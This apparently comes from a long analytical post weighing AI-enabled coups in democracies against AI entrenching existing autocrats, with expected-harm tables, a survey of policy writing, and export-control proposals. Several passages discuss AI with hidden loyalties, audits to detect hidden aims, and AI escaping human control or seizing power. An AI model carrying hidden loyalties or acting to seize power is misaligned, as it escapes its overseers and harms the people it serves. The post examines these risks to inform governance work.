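A LessWrong reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would become much harder once AI systems replaced human researchers, because there would be no employees to leak secrets and no way to plant a human spy. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The claim about copying is plausible for research secrets but less so for robots and chips, which a country has to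 sell to profit from them abroad.

In late 2026, there is little sign of the kind of lead this would take. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still share the lead, and the public waited only two months for a model of Claude Mythos's class. The technology also spreads abroad, often with the US government's approval. Saudi Aramco and Russia's T-Bank use Chinese models, and the US has let approved buyers in the UAE import as many advanced chips as they like. A usurper could stop the exports and merge the American companies, but he could not take back the models and chips that other countries already had.

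The head of a company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines a company that has $1 trillion worth of factories and machines and nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion within the nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson originally estimated, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, but the company would also have to keep the government from intervening.

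### Who could still contain the regime

Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument, but it might decide the outcome. Other governments that expected to become powerless would have reason to attack the usurper's data centres while they still could. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states. An automated army could suppress resistance and enforce the ruler's choice of heir, leaving war as the main danger to him.

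No coalition could safely invade the United States even today, because it has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also protect Russia and China from an American usurper, as long as their missiles can reach him. A Forethought podcast discusses whether dominance in space could change this. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity, enough to deploy missile interceptors in orbit and perhaps to keep its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. The podcast's guest expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. However, a usurper might be willing to use it.

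Resources in space could also make a country's temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected much of the rest would have far more energy than all the others. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming such resources just by taking them. That understanding would bind a usurper only if others were strong enough to enforce it.

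For the first few years, other democracies would have strong leverage over someone who seized power in the United States. ASML, which makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, is Dutch, and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off the usurper's supply of new chips. They might not dare to, because both rely on American military support. The loss of their strongest ally would then weaken the democracies when they most needed to act together.

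America's allies could afford their own defence without its help. Together with the United States they produce more than half of world output, so they produce at least as much as it does. They would find it harder to replace American AI, since the main alternative is Chinese. American support for democracy has also long been selective. The United States protects the Gulf monarchies and has attached no conditions about repression to their chip deals, so democrats abroad would lose a less reliable supporter than the premise implies.

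### Whether power grabs select for cruel rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give reasons to expect a usurper to be dangerous. They focus on four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits often crave power, and the traits may help them get it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the standard examples. The most dangerous of them control their impulses and hide their character, so their colleagues may see nothing wrong until it is too late. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that fanatical ideology could make a ruler destructive even if he took no pleasure in cruelty.

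The historical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that people find more signs of malevolence in rulers who caused great harm and may overlook the same signs in rulers who did good. Political instability and extremist ideology may also explain much of the killing. Some autocrats governed comparatively well, including Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union.

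Even if malevolent people are much more likely to try to seize power, most usurpers may not be malevolent. Suppose that 1% of the people in a position to seize power have these traits to a dangerous degree, and that they are ten times as likely to try as everyone else. About 9% of those who try will then be malevolent. If they are fifty times as likely to try, the share is 34%. Either share is alarming, because a usurper might rule without restraint.

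A bigger problem for the comparison is that entrenched autocrats have often gone through the same selection. Stalin and Mao fought their way up inside revolutionary parties, and neither overthrew a working democracy. A usurper is probably worse than the elected president he replaces, but there is little reason to think he is worse than the personal dictators AI would keep in power elsewhere. The premise is more plausible when usurpers are compared with hereditary kings, most of whom never had to fight for the throne.

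AI might also change what kind of person succeeds in seizing power. A company head who seized power using software with hidden loyalties would need a lot of technical foresight but would have to charm or frighten fewer people than an ordinary plotter. It is therefore unclear whether such a ruler would have worse values than the average person, though like nearly everyone, he would almost certainly have worse values than an ideal ruler.

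A ruler with average values could still do great harm because nobody could correct him. Moral views have improved partly because people had to defend them in public, which a dictator doesn't have to do. If power is shared, groups with different values can also bargain, so that each gets some of what it cares about most. However, AI persuasion might spoil public argument even in free countries, and a thoughtful ruler could set up AI-assisted debates to test his own opinions, though his subjects would depend on his choosing to listen.

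A ruler who ended the race between AI companies might also prevent a worse disaster. Suppose rule by one person would destroy a tenth of the future's value and AI escaping human control would destroy all of it. If the chance of AI escaping were more than 10%, and the usurper could remove that danger completely, the world would be better off with him. But he would have seized power by trusting AI systems he had no safe way to test, so we have little reason to expect him to remove the danger. The forum post from Forethought also mentions an earlier argument that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

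### What people would lose, and for how long

Davidson told Filan (2025) on the AXRP podcast that a coup in the United States would be very bad because the country has so much good government to lose. Most past coups did less damage because they happened in countries that were already badly governed. This is a good reason to think a coup in the United States would be worse than one in a dictatorship, but it doesn't show that it would be worse than keeping a dictatorship in place, because people who would otherwise have become free lose the same years of good government.

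Nearly six billion people already live under autocracy. Worldwide rule by an American usurper would replace their current autocrats with another, though it might also end their chance of becoming free later. The roughly two billion people who live in democracies would lose their freedom immediately.

A seizure might not last, either. Democracy later returned after 54% of the breakdowns of the past 30 years. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became very unpopular and handed power back because it could not run the country without the cooperation of the rest of society. With today's AI, an American usurper would face the same problem on a much larger scale. If AI could do the work of the people who refused to cooperate, past recoveries would be weak evidence about his chances of keeping power.

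### Combining harm with likelihood

Expected harm is the number of cases multiplied by the harm each one does. If entrenchment is k times as likely as a seizure, a seizure must be more than k times as bad for seizures to have the greater expected harm.

An easy mistake is to take k from one group of countries and the harm from another. If today's AI preserves three autocracies and destroys 1.4 democracies over ten years, k is about 2. But few of those democracies lead in AI. The chance that AI causes a seizure in the United States in that time is only about 0.5%, so k for an American seizure is about 600. Combining the harm of an American seizure with a k of 2 would overstate the importance of that seizure almost 300 times.

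The table shows the rule applied to two sets of values. The first set counts people and years and assumes today's AI. The three preserved autocracies account for about 2.5 billion lost person-years of democracy, or 0.83 billion each. Twenty years without democracy in the United States would account for 6.8 billion.

The second set gives weight to control over the long-term future and assumes that AI replaces soldiers and officials throughout the ten years. Under these assumptions, AI preserves 28 autocracies, and Davidson's guess about the United States implies an added risk of about 2.8%. The calculation also assumes that a usurper has a 30% chance of ruling the whole world for 1,000 years, and that eight billion people would otherwise have lived in democracies for half that time.

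| | People and years | Control over the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies that AI preserves | 3 | 28 |
| Chance that AI causes a seizure in the United States | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| k | 600 | 1,000 |
| Loss per preserved autocracy, in person-years | 0.83 billion | 0.83 billion |
| Loss per American seizure, in person-years | 6.8 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| How many times as bad a seizure is | 8 | 1,450 |
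| Which matters more | Entrenchment, about 70 times | Seizure, about 1.5 times |

The first result is hard to overturn. If losing freedom were twice as bad as never gaining it, an American seizure would be 16 times as bad as a preserved autocracy, which is still far short of 600. If American democracy returned after five years, the seizure would be only twice as bad as the preserved autocracy.

The second result depends almost entirely on the 30% chance of worldwide rule for 1,000 years. A seizure matters more than entrenchment only if that chance is above about 21%. A fair guess is between 5% and 10%, because the usurper would have to gain most of the world's output, keep others from copying his technology and overcome rivals with nuclear weapons. At 10%, entrenchment matters about twice as much. But if his rule would last 10,000 years, a chance of just over 2% is enough for the seizure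 to matter more. So people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which outcome is worse if they give different weight to the distant future.

Anyone who counts the distant future when weighing seizures should also count it when weighing entrenchment. China has 1.4 billion people. If they would otherwise live in a democracy for half of the next 1,000 years, each extra percentage point of risk that their rulers lock in their power means 7 billion fewer expected person-years of democracy. Two extra points would reverse the second result.

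If China took the lead in AI, its rulers might also come to dominate other countries without needing a coup. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests slowing autocracies down with export controls as well as restricting the use of AI in coups. A regime's reach depends on how far its country leads in AI, regardless of whether its ruler seized power recently or inherited it from his party.

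## Explaining why AI safety writing attends more to new seizures

AI safety writers focus on new seizures of power mainly because the strongest AI companies are American and because the writers expect to influence companies and democratic governments but not autocrats. These reasons justify saying little about how Iran's police use AI, but they don't justify overlooking what democracies sell to autocrats.

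### What nine texts cover

Forethought's April 2025 report on coups shaped much of the later writing, including Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, and the 2026 LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*. Writers on competition with China start from a different worry. In 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which the Chinese Communist Party has nearly caught up.

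| Text | Who might misuse AI | Countries used as examples | Main recommendations | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) | Company heads, heads of state, military officials | United States, perhaps China later | Audits, wider access to the best AI, several suppliers | Seizure |
| 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration* (2025) | Executives of an invented AI company | United States | AI that follows the law, audits, data centres in other democracies | Seizure |
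| Longview Philanthropy (2026) | Small groups in companies and governments | Democracies in general | Work in twelve areas, from autonomous weapons to surveillance law | Seizure |
| The LessWrong map (2026) | Owners of AI, leaders with loyal AI staff | Mostly the United States | Joint approval of major actions, audits | Seizure |
| Stead and Hobbs (2026) | Repressive governments, plotters, companies | United States, Taiwan | A shared framework for more research | Both |
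| 80,000 Hours, *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024, since revised) | Totalitarian rulers | Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, North Korea, Cambodia | AI governance, defensive technology, stronger democratic institutions | Both |
| Amodei (2026) | Chinese Communist Party first, AI companies last | China, United States | A chip ban, AI for democracies' defence, limits on its use at home | Existing autocrats |
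| Anthropic (2026) | Chinese Communist Party | China, United States | Tighter chip controls, faster adoption in democracies | Existing autocrats |
| Carrozza and colleagues (2026) | The Chinese government and its surveillance customers | China, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Indonesia | Rules for surveillance, pressure on technology firms, support for critics | Existing and aspiring autocrats |

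The table can't show how common each emphasis is, because the last three texts are there as counterexamples. The agreement among the first four is also weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems, because they have a common origin. Rose Hadshar co-wrote the coup report and then wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. An earlier 80,000 Hours article, *AI-enabled power grabs*, was "largely based" on the same report, and the LessWrong post links to both the report and Hadshar's profile.

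Even within this group, people disagree about whom to fear, but the people they have in mind don't already run autocracies. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing her work, that some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* also treats the contest between American AI companies and the American government as the main problem.

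Amodei's ranking is the clearest exception. He puts China first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that compete in AI come second, and autocracies with large data centres but no frontier companies come third. He also thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

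### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two dangers

80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating and rates stable totalitarianism lower, as "sometimes recommended". The lower rating depends partly on a rough calculation by Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of totalitarianism. For roughly the next century, he gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives 0.3%.

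This figure is of little use for judging how likely ordinary autocrats are to entrench themselves, because success in Clare's last step requires a decisive advantage over rival powers. One of the four routes he describes needs no such advantage, because a government only entrenches itself in one large country, using technology it has bought, copied or stolen. The 25% chance that anyone tries also looks low for this route, since most autocrats already use whatever helps them stay in power. If someone were certain to try and had a 20% chance of success at home, the total would be 5%.

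Althaus, who studies malevolent rulers, also thinks the risk is higher. He cites Clare's estimate as 1 in 30,000, but the article now gives a figure about 90 times higher, so a ranking based on the estimate deserves little confidence. He questions Clare's argument that other countries have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. That argument is even weaker for autocrats who repress only their own people, and the United States is selling chips to several of them.

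Hadshar's profile gives no probability for extreme power concentration, so readers can't check whether it is the likelier danger. The profile also covers far more than coups, including companies becoming richer than governments and the public losing its ability to understand what is happening. In an 80,000 Hours interview, she describes an America that still holds elections while a few oligarchs make the important decisions. She mentions Russia as a country where elections don't produce democratic government today.

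### Why the writers look to the United States

The location of frontier AI explains part of the emphasis. Forethought thinks a coup could have worldwide effects in the leading AI country, which is "currently the US, possibly China in future". Chatham House finds that most frontier research, investment and computing power is in those two countries, though it thinks the race may become more spread out. This is a fair reason to write less about Russia, Iran and the Gulf, but it doesn't explain why the first four texts in the table contain so little about China's own rulers. In Hadshar's invented scenario, China matters mainly because Washington, fearing it, puts all American AI development under one secret council.

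The best-documented explanation is that AI safety writers and their readers have little influence over entrenched autocracies, since the writers give this reason themselves. Longview plans to focus on democracies because changing how authoritarian governments use AI "seems much less tractable", although it accepts proposals on autocracies. Clare points out that few of his readers can affect the wars, revolts and successions that bring down totalitarian regimes. Forethought says that its analysis of coups applies to any political system but that its safeguards are specific to democracies. Parliamentary oversight of a ruler's AI doesn't work if the ruler chooses the members.

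But people who cannot influence autocrats directly may still be able to influence the suppliers those autocrats depend on, if the suppliers are in democracies. Nobody in London or San Francisco can persuade the Saudi interior ministry to respect critics, but American officials can attach conditions to the chips it buys. The literature on coups discusses AI companies' contracts with democratic governments in detail and says much less about contracts with autocracies.

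A third reason is that a coup with AI resembles a takeover by AI, which this community has studied for years. The LessWrong post quotes Tom Davidson's comparison between a superhuman AI that seizes power for its own harmful aims and an AI that seizes power for the small group controlling it. The same audit could find a hidden aim in either case. Auditing skills are of little use against the cameras in Tehran, which have no hidden aim and do what the police bought them to do. Researchers can therefore move from AI takeover to coups much more easily than to policing in autocracies.

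Clare lists V-Dem, Freedom House and several think tanks as organisations that already study autocracies. They also study failing democracies, so their work is no reason to concentrate on one outcome over the other. Clare argues that hardly any of them are considering how a technological breakthrough could lead to conquest or permanent rule.

The idea that authors write about their own countries has the least support. Forethought and 80,000 Hours are based in Britain, yet their main examples are American. Amodei is American but puts China first among the threats he discusses. Most of these writers do hope to be read by people at American AI companies, but that falls under the explanation about influence.

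### How few people work on each danger

80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full-time. The LessWrong post puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. As of September 2025, the only public grant programme 80,000 Hours knew of was worth $4 million.

Funding has become easier to find since then. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, so two at the top of that range would equal the earlier programme's entire funding. It also offered to pay for people to retrain. A grantmaker at Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, commented on Hadshar's forum post that the danger seemed at least as great as AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027.

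For totalitarianism, the figure depends almost entirely on which work is counted. Clare knew of nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism. He estimated the yearly budgets of think tanks and institutes doing related work at $10 million to $100 million. Counting government aid would make the figure much larger, since the US Congress provided $315 million in 2024 for the National Endowment for Democracy alone. Clare also considered including part of NATO countries' military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023.

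A fair comparison is between the few dozen people who work on AI and power concentration and those who study what AI does for autocrats and how to limit it. Nobody appears to have counted the second group, which includes Carrozza and colleagues, who have a three-year project on how civil society can counter digital authoritarianism. A common mistake is to count everyone who works on human rights instead, which makes entrenchment look like a crowded field. American cuts to democracy aid since 2025 have also made it less safe to assume that somebody else will do this work.

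### The people this leaves out

The obvious criticism is that this emphasis neglects most of the people who already live without political freedom. Some 74% of humanity lives in autocracies. Fortune (2026) reports V-Dem's finding that 41% live in autocratizing countries, but that figure is a worse measure of the neglect because it misses the most entrenched regimes.

Carrozza and colleagues similarly think that public debate concentrates on AI's threats to democratic societies, such as deepfakes and disinformation, and may ignore a more important contest over whether Chinese-style surveillance becomes normal in developing countries. They want democracies to define where facial recognition is acceptable, rebuild trustworthy sources of information, press technology companies on human rights and keep supporting people who speak out under autocracy.

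This only partly supports the criticism of AI safety writing. They criticize a debate about disinformation more than one about coups, and they worry more about aspiring autocracies than established ones. Their fourth proposal is the most relevant to entrenchment, because someone convinced that AI makes dictators invincible might abandon the dissidents who could still prove otherwise.

Defenders of the emphasis can reply that a few dozen people can't cover everything and should work where they have influence. Preventing a new dictatorship also keeps the number of people under autocracy from growing. Hadshar's profile does call the lack of free elections for almost six billion people a problem in its own right. These replies justify specialisation by a small group, but not a claim that seizures are the larger danger, and they become weaker as the field grows and can cover more.

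### Measures that help with both and measures that trade

Some measures reduce both dangers, while others reduce one by increasing the other.

| Measure | Entrenchment of autocrats | Seizure in a democracy | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres spread across allied democracies | Lower, if autocracies get fewer | Lower | No single government holds most of the chips |
| Limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Lower, if suppliers comply | Lower | Both kinds of ruler use the same tools |
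| Conditions about repression on AI exports | Lower | Little change | Sellers have influence that critics at home lack |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Little change | Lower | It replaces the refusals of soldiers and officials |
| Open release of strong models | Higher | Lower | Rivals and watchdogs get the same AI as the government |
| A ban on chip sales to China | Lower | Perhaps higher | Chips are what China most lacks |
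| One national AI project in the United States | Perhaps lower | Higher | It may keep a democracy ahead |

Spreading data centres across democracies looks like the best of these. Longview Philanthropy argues that it would keep one country from holding most of the world's computing power and keep democracies ahead of authoritarian rivals. The Gulf monarchies attract data centres by offering money and energy, so democracies would have to match those terms. Even then, the head of an American company that runs data centres in Norway, Japan and Canada would control all three unless local law gave somebody else the power to stop him.

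AI that follows the law protects democracies much better than it protects people in autocracies, where the ruler writes the law. A Saudi policing system could obey every law and still help imprison critics. Longview asks what an AI should do with an order that is legal at home but would cause mass harm or break international law. Companies that want their models to resist both new and entrenched autocrats need an answer, perhaps a short list of acts forbidden in every country, such as tracking peaceful critics.

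Open release has the reverse problem. If everyone can download a strong model, a president or company head is less likely to have exclusive access, but every secret police force gets the model too. Giving access to parliaments, courts and independent auditors keeps much of the benefit without equipping every autocrat. 80,000 Hours recommends this for systems too dangerous to share widely. It also favours tighter security inside AI companies, which concentrates power a little by slowing the spread of AI but makes hidden loyalties harder to insert.

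### Staying ahead of China

A single American AI project could guard its secrets in one place, and without domestic rivals it would be under less pressure to neglect safety. Both advantages might matter a great deal if China were close behind. But the project would put the strongest AI in the country under one small group of leaders. Forethought advises governments to avoid merging AI projects unless this is needed to reduce other risks, and to protect the merged project against coups if they go ahead.

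An American lead in AI would do more to protect other countries from China than to free the Chinese. Amodei warns that even if rival powers hold each other in check, each could repress its own population. He hopes a leading coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and use its intelligence services to weaken them from within. That may limit what autocracies do abroad, but it is a doubtful way to remove a nuclear-armed government that watches its people with its own AI models.

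The case for chip restrictions is stronger because they directly limit what an autocrat can build. Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he thinks China is several years behind in producing the best ones in large numbers. Restrictions would do little to limit today's surveillance, which needs few chips, but would do much more to hinder a later attempt to replace officials and soldiers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't refute it.

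The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't show that it threatens others. On this view, the US government should ask whether China is aggressive. This is a reasonable objection to an arms race justified as self-defence, but it doesn't apply to restrictions meant to protect Chinese people, who Amodei agrees are the most likely victims.

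The risk at home deserves more weight. The Decoder notes that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified American networks through partners including Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. It concludes that Amodei's effort to defend democracy from foreign autocrats could strengthen autocracy in the United States. To limit this risk, Amodei would rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda entirely and treat autonomous weapons with great caution. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for asking for similar limits, which shows how hard they are to secure once a government depends on AI for defence.

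We can roughly estimate how much extra danger at home a ban on selling chips to China could justify. If today's AI raises the chance that China's rulers survive the next ten years by 1.3 percentage points, and half of such regimes would otherwise give way to a democracy lasting 20 years, the expected loss is about 180 million person-years of freedom. A ban that removed a tenth of this would save 18 million. AI's added risk of a seizure of power in America, at 0.5%, carries an expected loss of 34 million. The ban would therefore do more harm than good if it raised that risk by more than about half, to nearly 0.8%. Selling fewer chips to China seems unlikely to raise it that much by itself, but merging the American AI companies into one project easily could.

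### Dividing effort

The best division of effort depends on how much of each danger the next person or dollar can remove. With today's AI, entrenchment accounts for about 70 times as many expected person-years as an American seizure, so work on the American danger would have to remove a share 70 times as large to do as much good. The ratio falls to between three and four if seizures in all democracies count and each lasts 20 years. It also falls to about two for someone who considers the long-term future and gives an American usurper a 10% chance of ruling the world for 1,000 years.

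It is easy to believe that effort against new seizures achieves two or four times as much as effort against entrenchment, since a company can adopt an audit next month and a dictator has no reason to. A 70-fold difference is much harder to believe, because people working against entrenchment can still influence export rules and suppliers. People who know how to examine models should probably still work on hidden loyalties, while specialists in trade, surveillance or particular autocracies can do more about entrenchment. A funder who can pay for both shouldn't spend everything on preventing seizures just because more AI researchers apply.

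Work on new seizures and work on entrenched autocrats also carry different risks. Hadshar warns that publicising how a small group could seize power might give such a group ideas or persuade rivals to act first. She therefore advises most people to keep the danger in mind without working on it directly. Research on entrenchment reveals less that dictators could use, because they already know why they want surveillance, but researchers who contact dissidents carelessly can get those dissidents arrested.

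Export conditions avoid both problems, and neither side has given them much attention. Before it renews the Emirati firm G42's chip import permission in April 2027, the Commerce Department could require that no police or security agency use the chips to track peaceful critics, and could ask for records that let inspectors check compliance.
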